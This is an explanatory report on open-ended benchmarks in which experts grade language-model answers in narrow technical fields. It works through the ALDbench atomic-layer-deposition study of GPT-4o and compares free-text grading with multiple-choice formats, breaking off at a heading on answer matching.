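# Open-ended, expert-graded benchmarks for testing language models in a narrow technical field

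## What an open-ended, expert-graded benchmark is

An open-ended, expert-graded benchmark is a test in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answers questions in its own words and specialists in the subject grade the answers. Researchers have built such tests for fields as narrow as the growth of thin films one atomic layer at a time, or the physics of a single family of superconductors. They want to find out whether a model is good enough at the subject to help people who already work in it.

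The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a physical mark used as a reference point for measuring heights. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes an AI benchmark as a set of test data and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The data represent a task, and the metric combines successes and failures on individual outputs into one number. A later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), adds "human-in-the-loop interactions" to the test data. That addition matters when people do the grading, because the graders are then part of the benchmark, and different experts may score the same answers differently.

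In an open-ended, expert-graded benchmark, the model answers questions in free text instead of choosing from options, and people who do research or professional work in the field grade the answers. The benchmarks in this report also cover fields so narrow that few people can grade the answers. A school essay exam has free-text answers and human graders too, but thousands of teachers can grade it. For a question about how one superconductor behaves near a phase transition, there may be only a few dozen qualified graders worldwide, and some of them will have written the papers that a good answer draws on.

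### From general tests to specialist ones

Expert grading of free answers is older than language models. In the early 2000s, the company Vulcan gave three research teams four months to build computer systems that could take an advanced high-school chemistry exam with mostly open-ended questions. Three chemists then independently graded the answers and explanations. According to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, some graded more strictly than others, but they all ranked the systems in the same order.

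Most tests of language models instead used questions that a program could mark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known general-knowledge test, MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students collected from free material online. The researchers chose this format because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, whereas a program can mark a letter from A to D instantly. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, got 43.9% right, against 25% for guessing. By 2026 several leading models had scored above 90%, and reports on some of the newest ones no longer gave an MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). MMLU had reached saturation, which means that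 the best models score too high for the benchmark to separate them.

Specialists began to build their own tests in about 2023, partly because they suspected that multiple-choice scores overstated the models' abilities. Saturation was not the main reason. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) had tested a Google model that answered 67.6% of US medical licensing questions correctly, more than 17 points above the previous record. When the same model wrote long answers to medical questions, a panel of clinicians judged only 61.9% of them to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. The long-answer questions were ones that ordinary people ask about their health, not the licensing questions, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. The results did show that a model could set an exam record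 and still write many long answers that clinicians would not endorse.

The other reason was that general tests draw on school, university and licensing material, and cover little of what a working specialist needs to know. For *Nuclear QA*, Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues (2023) therefore had experts write 100 nuclear-science questions from scratch. Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024) did much the same for atomic layer deposition, a way of growing thin films, in *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*.

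Open-ended benchmarks do not seem to saturate more slowly than closed ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks, found high or very high saturation in 29, and saw no meaningful difference in saturation between the two formats. The reason to use open-ended questions must therefore be what graders can see in the answers.

### From question to score

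An invented example from ice-core research shows the stages. A glaciologist writes the question: "How much older is the ice in the Vostok core than the air trapped in it, and why?" Vostok is a Russian station on the East Antarctic plateau. The glaciologist also writes a reference answer, which is the answer, or list of expected points, that the question writer regards as correct:

- Air moves through the porous upper snow until the pores close, so the air is younger than the ice around it.
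- At Vostok the pores close roughly 100 metres down.
- Under present conditions the gap is about 3,000 years.
- In the coldest periods, when less snow fell, it was about twice as large.

Colleagues then check the list. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), experts with at least five years of professional experience drafted the reference answers, and at least two others reviewed each one for accuracy, completeness and clarity. A single reference still cannot cover every acceptable answer. In some fields, experts may be unable to write a reference answer at all. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), on life cycle assessment (the study of a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal), notes that certain problems have no standard answer, only a clear and appropriate argument in a given context. Its graders instead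 rated answers to such problems on a scale.

Next the organisers put the question to the model in a fresh session, so that it can't pick up hints from earlier questions. Suppose the model replies that the ice is older because air keeps circulating through the snow until the pores seal, about ten metres down, and that the age difference ranges from decades to several thousand years, depending on temperature and snowfall.

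The mechanism is right. The depth is wrong by a factor of ten, and the model gives it as plainly as everything else. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination. The range of years is true of ice cores in general, but the question was about Vostok. What the answer lacks there is specificity, or exactness. (The word also applies to questions, where it means how exact an answer the question demands.)

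Two experts now read the answer without knowing which system wrote it, which is called blind grading. Each gives a mark from 1 to 5 for accuracy and another for specificity. The first gives 4 for accuracy and 2 for specificity, considering the depth a slip in an otherwise sound explanation. The second, who studies how snow turns into ice, gives 2 and 3. The averages are 3 for accuracy and 2.5 for specificity. The organisers then average over all the questions to get the model's score, which doesn't show that the two glaciologists disagreed about how much ten metres matters.

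### Two ways of grading

The marks in the example are holistic grades, meaning that the grader gives a whole answer one mark on a stated quality. The rubric is the set of written grading rules, and for holistic grades it can be as short as a phrase for each end of the scale.

A criterion rubric is instead a list of things to check in an answer, often written for one question only, and the grader decides on each item separately. If the four reference points on Vostok are the criteria, the model's answer meets the one about the mechanism, misses the ones about the depth and the colder periods, and perhaps half meets the one about the present gap. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026) describes a scoring rule that allows half marks. Faculty members and students at Tsinghua University marked each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and an answer's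 score was 100 times the mean of its four marks. The Vostok answer would get 37.5, which looks much worse than 3 out of 5.

Under this rule, the false depth loses no more points than saying nothing about depth. A rubric can correct for that with negative points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, every criterion has a positive or negative value, and the grader marks it as met or not met, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Writing such rubrics takes considerable work. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by a physician, and the lists average about 11 criteria, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

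### Difficulty and agreement

Experts often rate the difficulty of the questions as well as grading the answers. Rated difficulty is how hard experts judge a question to be. Empirical difficulty is how often a given group of people or models fails it, and it depends heavily on the group. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues found that crowd workers without special training got 34.5% right, and estimated that experts in each subject would get about 90%. Rated and empirical difficulty can also differ. A glaciologist might call the Vostok question easy because students learn it early, while most models fail to give a definite number.

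When two experts grade the same answers, the organisers can measure how far they agree. The plain percentage misleads, because graders who are generous to nearly everything will agree often by accident. An agreement coefficient corrects for this, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The most familiar one, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts each accept 80 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 74. By chance alone they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so $p_e$ is 0.68, and kappa is 0.06 divided by 0.32, or about 0.19. Agreement of 74% turns out to be only slightly better than luck.

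A low coefficient can result from a vague rubric or from experts holding different views of the science, as the two glaciologists might, and the coefficient alone does not show which. For this reason, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed how researchers in computational linguistics use human graders in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, warn against treating a reported coefficient as sufficient evidence of quality. Among the papers they read with more than one grader, only about half reported agreement at all. The perovskite study collected 12,800 ratings on 3,200 answers, or four per answer, which works out to one grader per criterion, so there is no second rating to compare.

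### Automated graders and search

An automated grader is a language model that grades answers, usually by applying a rubric. In HealthBench, the program sends the grading model the conversation and one rubric criterion at a time, and gets back an explanation and a verdict of true or false. Under the grader prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, "true" on a negative criterion means that the fault is present, so a good answer should earn "false".

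The rubric still contains the experts' knowledge, but a machine now decides whether an answer meets it. In *SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of scientific exams, the best automated grader's marks correlated at 0.948 with the experts' marks for whole exams, but for single questions the best correlation was around 0.7. Errors on single questions can cancel out in a total, so a grader may rank models well and still mark individual answers inaccurately.

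The last choice is what the model may consult. In a "closed-book" test, the model cannot search, so the score reflects only what it learned in training. With search, the score also reflects how well the system finds and reads sources. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared web search with a curated library of papers on superconductors. If the questions have been published, a system with search may look up the reference answer, and one without search may have seen it in training. Contamination means that a model's training data contains benchmark questions or answers.

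### What expert grading costs

An expert who reads the Vostok answer notices that the mechanism is sound, the depth is wrong, the range is evasive and the ice age is missing. A multiple-choice item on the same point would record only one letter. Getting the extra detail takes hours of scarce experts' time. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that cancer specialists who label data cost up to $500 an hour, and that some tasks take several hours.

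Experts also have to grade a new set of answers for every new model, whereas MMLU can be rerun without people. To add a fifth system to the perovskite comparison, experts would have to grade 800 more answers and make 3,200 more ratings. If they had grown stricter or more lenient since the first round, the new score would not be comparable with the old ones unless they also regraded some of the earlier answers. Results also become dated before they are published. Guo and colleagues collected their answers in December 2024 and were writing up in November 2025, and they acknowledge that their method does not scale to newer models.

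Researchers have responded by using human evaluation less often. Mei and colleagues counted papers on generating long texts at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, and found that the share with human evaluation fell from 66% (192 of 289) in 2023 to 44% (351 of 806) in 2025. Half of the papers they read in full used a language model as a judge, and a fifth of those relied on the model alone to judge at least some qualities of the text.

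## A complete example from atomic layer deposition

ALDbench, the Argonne National Laboratory benchmark on growing thin films, is small enough to describe in full, from the writing of its questions to the last statistical test. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2024 and published the journal version in April 2025. They reported results for one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. The first gas, the precursor, reacts with the surface until no reactive sites are left. After the chamber is flushed, the second gas, the co-reactant, reacts with the new surface in the same self-limiting way. Each cycle adds roughly the same tiny thickness, called the growth per cycle, so an engineer controls the film's thickness by counting cycles.

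Engineers use atomic layer deposition (ALD) in microelectronics and energy devices. It suits a benchmark because many ALD processes have a well-defined growth per cycle, which gives graders numbers to check. Broader tests of materials science barely cover it. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026), by ALDbench's lead author, Yanguas-Gil, found that the questions on making materials in two such tests deal mainly with metallurgy.

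### The questions

Six of the eight authors, all specialists in ALD, wrote the questions independently. They aimed for what a researcher or graduate student new to a particular process would ask an AI assistant. The team then pooled the questions and edited them only so that each asked one thing and had an answer that someone could verify. This produced 70 questions, which the team afterwards sorted into four groups: 22 on how to grow a given material, 16 on details of particular processes, 27 on ALD in general and 5 on applications. Three examples:

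- "What is a good ALD process for MgF2?" The answer should name a precursor for the magnesium and another gas to supply the fluorine, preferably with a temperature.
- "How much nucleation delay is there in MoS2 ALD?" On some surfaces a film of molybdenum disulfide hardly grows during the first cycles, and the question is how long that lasts.
- A third question is whether a truly self-limited process can still give an uneven film over a large surface. No table of processes contains the answer, so the model has to reason from how ALD works.

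The choice of questions follows the authors' own research. Ten of the 70 questions concern a single material, molybdenum disulfide, and three concern a single ruthenium precursor. Two are about atomic layer etching, which removes material instead of adding it. A model that knew little about molybdenum disulfide would lose marks on ten questions. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues did not aim for full coverage, and the score reflects a model's knowledge of their topics better than its knowledge of ALD as a whole.

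### Rating the questions

Seven of the eight authors rated the questions and graded GPT-4o's answers. Six of the eight had written questions, so at least five of the reviewers were also question writers. The seven reviewers used six scales from 1 to 5, each labeled with a short phrase at both ends.

| Scale | 1 means | 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | easy, early graduate | hard, top expert |
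| Specificity of the question | general | specific, quantitative |
| Quality of the answer | very low quality | excellent |
| Specificity of the answer | too broad | targeted |
| Relevance of the answer | irrelevant fluff | relevant answer |
| Accuracy of the answer | all made up | all correct |

This grading is holistic, and its rubric is about as short as possible. The rubric does not describe the marks from 2 to 4, and the preprint describes no reference answers, so the experts had to rely on their own knowledge of the field.

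The mean difficulty was 2.7, slightly below the middle of the scale. Seven experts each rated 70 questions, and 37 of the 490 ratings were a 5, the mark for questions that only a few people in the field could answer. The experts disagreed widely on individual questions, but their personal averages were close together, so the disagreement can't come mainly from some experts rating everything as harder than others do. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues attribute it to specialisation. A chemist who grows metal films every week may find a question about ruthenium routine and one about water-filtration membranes hard, while a colleague who works on membranes may find the opposite. They did not calculate an agreement coefficient, so readers have to judge the extent of the disagreement by eye from the colour maps of the ratings.

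Specificity averaged 3.0, and the ratings clustered more around the middle. A question's average specificity correlated only weakly with its average difficulty (0.12), which makes sense because a specific question need not be difficult. For example, "Who invented ALD?" calls for an exact answer but no deep knowledge, while a broad question about which materials ALD cannot produce may need a great deal. With 70 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.12 to 0.35, and noisy ratings pull any correlation towards zero. The weak correlation is a good reason to collect both ratings, but it does not prove that the two properties are unrelated.

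### GPT-4o's grades

The team sent each question to GPT-4o separately through Argo, Argonne's internal gateway to commercial models. The model had no search tool and no instructions on how to answer. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0.1 so that it would nearly always pick the most likely one. They graded only one answer per question, so the results don't show how much a second answer would have differed.

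The experts chose which answers to review. Together they completed 236 reviews, or about 3.4 per answer, a little under half of the 490 needed for every expert to grade every answer. Being able to choose probably helped them stay within their specialities. It also means that their average grades come from different sets of answers, so a low average could reflect a strict grader or poor answers.

GPT-4o scored 3.7 for overall quality, 3.6 for specificity, 3.7 for relevance and 3.9 for accuracy. To get these scores, the team averaged each expert's grades and then averaged the seven results. This weights every expert equally, so a review by someone who graded ten answers counts for more than a review by someone who graded fifty. The experts' average grades for quality ranged from 3.2 to 4.1, a much wider spread than the 3.6 to 3.9 across the four scales.

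Yanguas-Gil and colleagues describe 3.7 as consistent with a passing grade, but the rubric has no pass mark. The experts also did not grade any human answers, so it is unclear whether a competent ALD researcher, writing without access to the literature, would have scored 4.8 or 3.9 on ALDbench. Singhal and colleagues, by contrast, could compare their model's answers with ones that clinicians had written.

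The four scales give more detail than a single mark. Accuracy was usually higher than overall quality, so the experts often considered an answer more correct than useful. Averaged by question, quality correlated with specificity at 0.75, with accuracy at 0.83 and with relevance at 0.84. In the 2026 review, Yanguas-Gil says that relevance tracks perceived quality more closely, but a difference of 0.01 between its correlation and that of accuracy is far too small to support that. Relevance is distinguished by its level, because its grades are close to the quality grades, while the accuracy grades are higher.

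### The 36% figure

The preprint's abstract qualifies the score of 3.7 by reporting that 36% of the questions (25 of 70) received at least one below-average score, meaning a quality grade of 1 or 2. A reader could easily take this to mean that GPT-4o answered more than a third of the questions badly.

Only 34 of the 236 quality grades were that low, which is 14.4%. Suppose that these low grades had landed on answers purely at random. An answer with 3.37 reviews, the average, would then receive at least one low grade with probability

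$$1 - (1 - 0.144)^{3.37} \approx 0.41$$

If low grades had nothing to do with which answer was being graded, the figure would thus be roughly 40%, or somewhat less if some answers had many reviews and others only one or two. The reported 36% is close to that.

The figure also depends on how many people grade each answer. For the same answers and the same rate of low grades, it would be 14% with one review per answer and about 66% if all seven experts graded everything. Benchmarks with different numbers of graders per answer therefore can't be compared on this measure.

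According to the published counts, 25 answers received a total of 34 low grades. Each of the 25 received at least one, which leaves nine more, so at most nine answers got a low grade from two or more experts and at least 16 got only one. Some of those 16 may have been bad answers whose flaws only a specialist with the right knowledge could spot, and others may have had one harsh grader.

The same caution applies to the other scales. On these, 41% of the questions received at least one low grade for specificity, 40% for relevance and 26% for accuracy. The preprint's discussion section gives a range of 15% to 35% across the four scales, which doesn't match these results. The share of all reviews with a low grade, about one in seven for quality, is a better summary because it doesn't grow with the number of graders.

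### The errors

The experts also read some of the answers closely. Questions on how to grow a material were especially useful because the team could check the suggested recipes against the literature and a public database of ALD processes. The team identified at least five suspected hallucinations.

One was in the answer about magnesium fluoride. GPT-4o listed several possible sources of fluorine: a complex of hydrogen fluoride and pyridine, titanium tetrafluoride, or gases such as nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) and sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆). Researchers have used the first two in ALD of metal fluorides, but Yanguas-Gil and colleagues could not find any report of magnesium fluoride grown with NF₃ or SF₆.

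The model took two gases that are used in the field and put them in the wrong process. Researchers have used SF₆ plasma to grow aluminium fluoride and lithium fluoride by ALD, and NF₃ appears in work on etching ALD films. A non-specialist would be unlikely to notice the mistake, since half of the list is right and the other half consists of fluorine compounds that ALD laboratories use. In a multiple-choice question, the model might have picked the hydrogen fluoride complex and received full marks.

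The word "suspected" matters because the experts showed that the process is missing from the literature, not that it would fail. Erwin Kessels, an ALD specialist at Eindhoven University of Technology, points out in AtomicLimits' *ALD/ALE 2026 in Tampa* (2026) that ALD researchers rarely report failed experiments. Perhaps nobody has tried a missing recipe, or several groups tried it and dropped it without reporting it. Either way, the question asked for a *good* process, so listing an unverified suggestion alongside established ones is a bad answer.

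Another suspected hallucination was cobalt nitrate as a precursor for cobalt oxide, and again the team could find no precedent for it. The model also made smaller mistakes with chemical names. It failed to identify a molybdenum compound as a member of a common class of precursors, and it wrote the parts of a magnesium compound's formula in the wrong order.

More often, the answers were true but vague. GPT-4o gave a range for the growth per cycle of zinc oxide from diethyl zinc and water, a much-studied process, when the experts wanted a single value. It did the same with temperatures. Almost every description of a process also listed precursors and co-reactants as though they could be combined freely. Water and ozone, for example, both react with trimethylaluminium to form aluminium oxide, but the growth per cycle differs between them, and many other pairs do not work at all. A student working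 from such a list could choose a combination that fails, even though every chemical on it works in other combinations.

But graders need to be careful about penalising ranges. According to AtomicLimits, even the growth per cycle can depend on the reactor design, how the precursor reaches the surface, how the substrate was prepared, the temperature calibration and how the film was measured. For some questions, a range is the right answer. One ALDbench question is about the typical growth per cycle of molybdenum disulfide, but it doesn't name a precursor or a temperature, so a single number would be falsely precise. Another specifies magnesium oxide, the exact precursor, water and 200 °C, so a wide range would be evasive. Graders using a scale from "too broad" to "targeted" each have to work out which case applies.

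GPT-4o generally explained the main features of self-limiting growth well. Its weaker answers were to questions that required it to reason about the consequences of those features.

### Harder questions and worse answers

The preprint also reports that the grades depended on the kind of question. *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, AIP, reports that the model gave mostly correct answers but struggled with the more difficult and specific questions. The evidence for this difference is weaker than these reports suggest.

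Yanguas-Gil and colleagues paired the grades in each review with the same expert's ratings of the question. They divided all marks into high (4 or 5) and lower (1 to 3). For each pair of an answer scale and a question scale, they counted how many reviews fell into each of the four combinations. With four scales for answers and two for questions, this gave eight two-by-two tables.

They applied Fisher's exact test to each table. Holding the row and column totals fixed, the test calculates the probability that chance alone would divide the reviews at least as unevenly as observed. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Three of the eight tables met that standard. Quality (p = 0.033) and relevance (p = 0.016) were lower for more difficult questions, and accuracy was lower for more specific questions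 (p = 0.007).

The preprint's table for quality and difficulty contains a misprint. Its four cells, 60, 38, 132 and 35, add up to 265, whereas each of the other seven tables adds up to 235. (The text reports 236 reviews, so one seems to be missing from the tables.) Changing the 132 to 102 corrects the total and the row and column sums. It also gives a p-value of about 0.03, in line with the published 0.033, while 132 would give one below 0.005. The authors evidently ran the test on the right numbers and mistyped one in the table.

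The row and column labels also appear to be swapped. As printed, only 67 of the 235 accuracy grades were 4 or 5. Even if those were all 5s and the rest were all 3s, the average would be less than 3.6, which is hard to reconcile with the reported score of 3.9. The printed labels also imply that experts rated the question's difficulty at 4 or 5 in 69% of the reviews, although the mean difficulty was 2.7. Swapping both sets of labels solves these problems and preserves the direction of every result that the authors describe.

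In the corrected table, 102 of the 162 quality grades on easier questions were 4 or 5, or 63%. On harder questions it was 35 of 73, or 48%. Given the totals, the probability of exactly this division is

$$P = \frac{\binom{162}{102}\binom{73}{35}}{\binom{235}{137}}$$

where 137 is the total number of high quality grades. The p-value is the sum of this probability and those of all other divisions that are no more likely.

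The eight comparisons below use the same correction to the labels. Each percentage is the share of grades that were 4 or 5.

| Answer scale | Question scale | Questions rated 1–3 | Questions rated 4–5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Difficulty | 63% | 48% | 0.033 |
| Specificity | Difficulty | 51% | 48% | 0.778 |
| Relevance | Difficulty | 62% | 45% | 0.016 |
| Accuracy | Difficulty | 73% | 67% | 0.350 |
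| Quality | Specificity | 61% | 54% | 0.339 |
| Specificity | Specificity | 53% | 45% | 0.280 |
| Relevance | Specificity | 59% | 53% | 0.342 |
| Accuracy | Specificity | 78% | 61% | 0.007 |

If there were no real differences and the eight tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 34%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is slightly too large to meet this threshold. Rounding doesn't change this, because any number that rounds to 0.007 is at least 0.0065.

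Bonferroni is too strict when tests overlap, as these do. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among results declared significant, but at the usual 5% level, none of the three results passes that either. Three or more p-values below 0.05 out of eight would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the tests were independent and there were no real effects, which counts in the paper's favour. But quality and relevance correlate at 0.84, so their links with difficulty are nearly the same finding.

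Fisher's test also treats the 235 reviews as independent, but they come from only 70 answers and seven experts. Reviews of the same answer reflect the same faults, although the near-random scatter of low grades suggests that this overlap may be modest. Each expert also rated both the question and the answer, so personal habits can produce a correlation that has nothing to do with GPT-4o, for example if an expert who tends to call questions hard also grades strictly. If the reviews carried as much information as 150 independent ones (a guess for illustration), the p-value of 0.007 would rise to roughly 0.03, and the p-value of 0.033 to roughly 0.09.

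All eight comparisons show lower grades on the harder or more specific questions. The two largest gaps, of about 17 percentage points each, are for relevance on difficult questions and accuracy on specific ones. This tendency is a good hypothesis to test on a new set of questions, but it does not establish three separate effects. Yanguas-Gil's 2026 review still lists all three as statistically significant. The accuracy of the answers differed little between easier and harder questions, though most readers would take "struggled" to refer to accuracy.

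The accuracy result is also hard to interpret. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues connect it with vague answers, saying that specific questions got imprecise replies and therefore lower grades. But they also describe those replies as factually correct, and a correct but vague answer should lose marks for specificity, not accuracy. The table shows nearly the reverse, with a clear gap in accuracy and a smaller, non-significant one in specificity. Some experts may have treated vagueness as inaccuracy, which the rubric doesn't prevent, or the answers to specific questions may really have contained more errors. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which, but someone could check the low-scoring answers, since Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2025) released GPT-4o's answers and the experts' evaluations in *aldbench*. The same data would allow an analysis that accounts for who graded which answers.

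### Newer models

OpenAI has long since superseded GPT-4o, but there seems to be no published rerun of ALDbench on a newer model. Yanguas-Gil's August 2026 review describes none. According to the review, the team had also tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only GPT-4o's answers were good enough to justify a separate study. The score of 3.7 therefore came from the best of the three models they tried.

The closest thing to an update is a different test from the same laboratory, summarised in the review. A model controlling an ALD reactor receives a request for a certain material and must work out which of the connected gases will produce it. Across 30 such tasks, with 1 as a perfect score, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-4o 0.72. OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.93, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78. GPT-4o's magnesium fluoride answer showed that it lacked this kind of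 knowledge about which gases make which film, so newer models would probably do better on that part of ALDbench. But a model that chooses from a short list of connected gases has little opportunity to invent a precursor, and it never has to decide how precise an answer should be. The laboratory has since moved on to agents that tune the process itself, as in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026).

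Contamination would now also be a problem for a rerun. The questions, answers and grades have been public since April 2025, and the preprint explains what is wrong with using NF₃ or SF₆ to grow magnesium fluoride. A newer model could get that question right because its training data included ALDbench.

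## Choosing between open answers and multiple choice

The organisers of the ice-core benchmark could put the Vostok question to a model in four ways:

- Multiple choice: "Under present conditions, how much older is the ice at Vostok than the air trapped in it? (A) 30 years (B) 300 years (C) 3,000 years (D) 30,000 years."
- True or false: "The ice in the Vostok core is older than the air trapped in it."
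- Short answer with a fixed key: "Under present conditions, how many years older is the ice than the air? Give one number." The key is 3,000, and a program accepts anything within, say, 15%.
- Long free text: the original question, which also asks why.

The model in the earlier example, which gave a range from decades to several thousand years, would get the true/false item right. On the multiple-choice item it might well pick C, since "several thousand" appears in only one option. On the short question it would have to give a single number and could easily get it wrong. Only the long answer would reveal its mistake about the depth at which the pores close.

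| Format | What the model does | Grading | Main cost | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picks the best of a few answers | A program compares letters | Writing good wrong options | Whether the model could have produced the answer |
| True/false | Accepts or rejects one statement | A program compares labels | Writing many items, because guesses succeed half the time | Reasons, and what the model would say unprompted |
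| Short answer, fixed key | Produces a number, name or phrase | A program for numbers, usually an automated grader for words | Finding questions with exactly one answer | Reasons, assumptions and partial knowledge |
| Long free text | Decides what matters and how exact to be, and explains it | Experts, or an automated grader with a rubric | Expert time for every answer of every model | Most of the field, because few questions fit the budget |

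### Recognising an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of sets. A question $Q$ has a set of correct answers $\mathcal{A}_Q$. In free text, the model has to produce a member of $\mathcal{A}_Q$, while in multiple choice it receives one member along with several wrong answers and only has to tell them apart. A model that could reliably judge whether any single answer is correct could solve every multiple-choice item by checking each option. But a model that can solve multiple-choice items can't necessarily judge a single answer, because picking the best option relies on one of them being correct.

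One example from Chandak and colleagues comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The task is to find the total change in entropy when fourteen grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The keyed answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.9 joules per kelvin. That number is not among the ten options, so a model given the list can use the mismatch to detect that it misread the question, and try again. Chandak and colleagues observed this behaviour in all the models they tested.

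Removing the answer options can lower scores substantially. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve current models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. An automated grader compared the free answers with the key, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. The options also made small models look closer to large ones than they were, since the larger model from each provider led the smaller one by 10.1 percentage points with options and 13.4 without.

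Some of the 31-point drop is probably unfair to the models. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all the questions, including any that make sense only with the options. When Chandak and colleagues prepared multiple-choice questions for free answers, they had to discard more than half, mostly because the question alone did not make clear what kind of answer was expected. For example, a doctor asked to name the next step for a patient, without options, may name a sensible step that isn't in the answer key.

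In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance if the model worked out its answer before seeing the options, then replied with only a letter. This is hard to enforce on reasoning models, which now include most leading models. They always write out a chain of thought before answering, so they start reasoning again once the options appear.

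### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected score $p$ is then

$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

The second equation is the usual correction for chance. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, applied it to 670 four-option problems in atmospheric science. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked the right option 80.1% of the time, which the correction reduces to (0.801 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 73.5%. They then hid the options and had the model write a program to calculate each answer. The calculated answer was within 5% of the answer key on 49.6% of the problems, and within 20% on 53.0%. Blind guessing therefore accounts for less than 7 points of the gap between the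 multiple-choice and open-answer scores, which is at least 27 points.

The transcripts show that much of the rest of the gap arose because models often calculated the same wrong value in both formats, then chose the nearest option when given a list. They sometimes remarked that their own result was not on it. Faulty answer keys also contributed. Ran and colleagues flagged 19 of the 67 templates used to generate the problems. Removing these raised the open-answer scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because a model can still pick the keyed answer from a list even when that answer is wrong. Even without the faulty templates, a gap of 12 to 27 points remained across the six models.

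The correction for guessing is too small when a model has partial knowledge. A model that knows half the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the rest will score 75% on average. The correction lowers this to 67%, although the model knows only 50% of the answers.

For true/false questions, $k$ is 2 and the formula becomes $2p - 1$, so a score of 80% is corrected to 60%. Guessing also adds noise. To measure a true level of 60% with the same precision, a four-option test needs about 1.6 times as many questions as an open-answer test with no lucky guesses, and a true/false test needs about 2.7 times as many.

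### Cues in the options

The formula also assumes that wrong options look as plausible as the right one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option with the question hidden. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, a two-option test of common misconceptions, it reached 83%.

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU because GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong ones, which should have made guessing harder. But after correction for chance, the score with the question hidden rose from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro. Some cues are easy to spot. In one biology item, the correct option is a list twice as long as most of the others. In the entropy question, "0" is the only option without a unit.

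These results show that the cues exist, but they don't show that models rely on them in an ordinary test. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model can also use knowledge of the subject, rather than these cues, to answer correctly without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the reasoning that models wrote while answering with the question hidden, and found that the models often tried to reconstruct the question. On a set of school science questions, the reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Reconstructing a question from four options takes some knowledge of the subject, although the models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

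Balepur and colleagues suggest finding bad items by reading the reasoning a model gives when it sees only the answer choices. In one item, the task was to pick what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this shortcut no longer worked.

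The order of the options can also change a model's choice. According to *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), earlier researchers found that removing the option letters made models less biased towards certain options but usually lowered their accuracy. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes giving the model many questions and one shared pool of answers to match to them. The organisers can also delete some of the correct answers and count how often the model still answers those questions. Neither measurement requires a judge.

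### Answer matching

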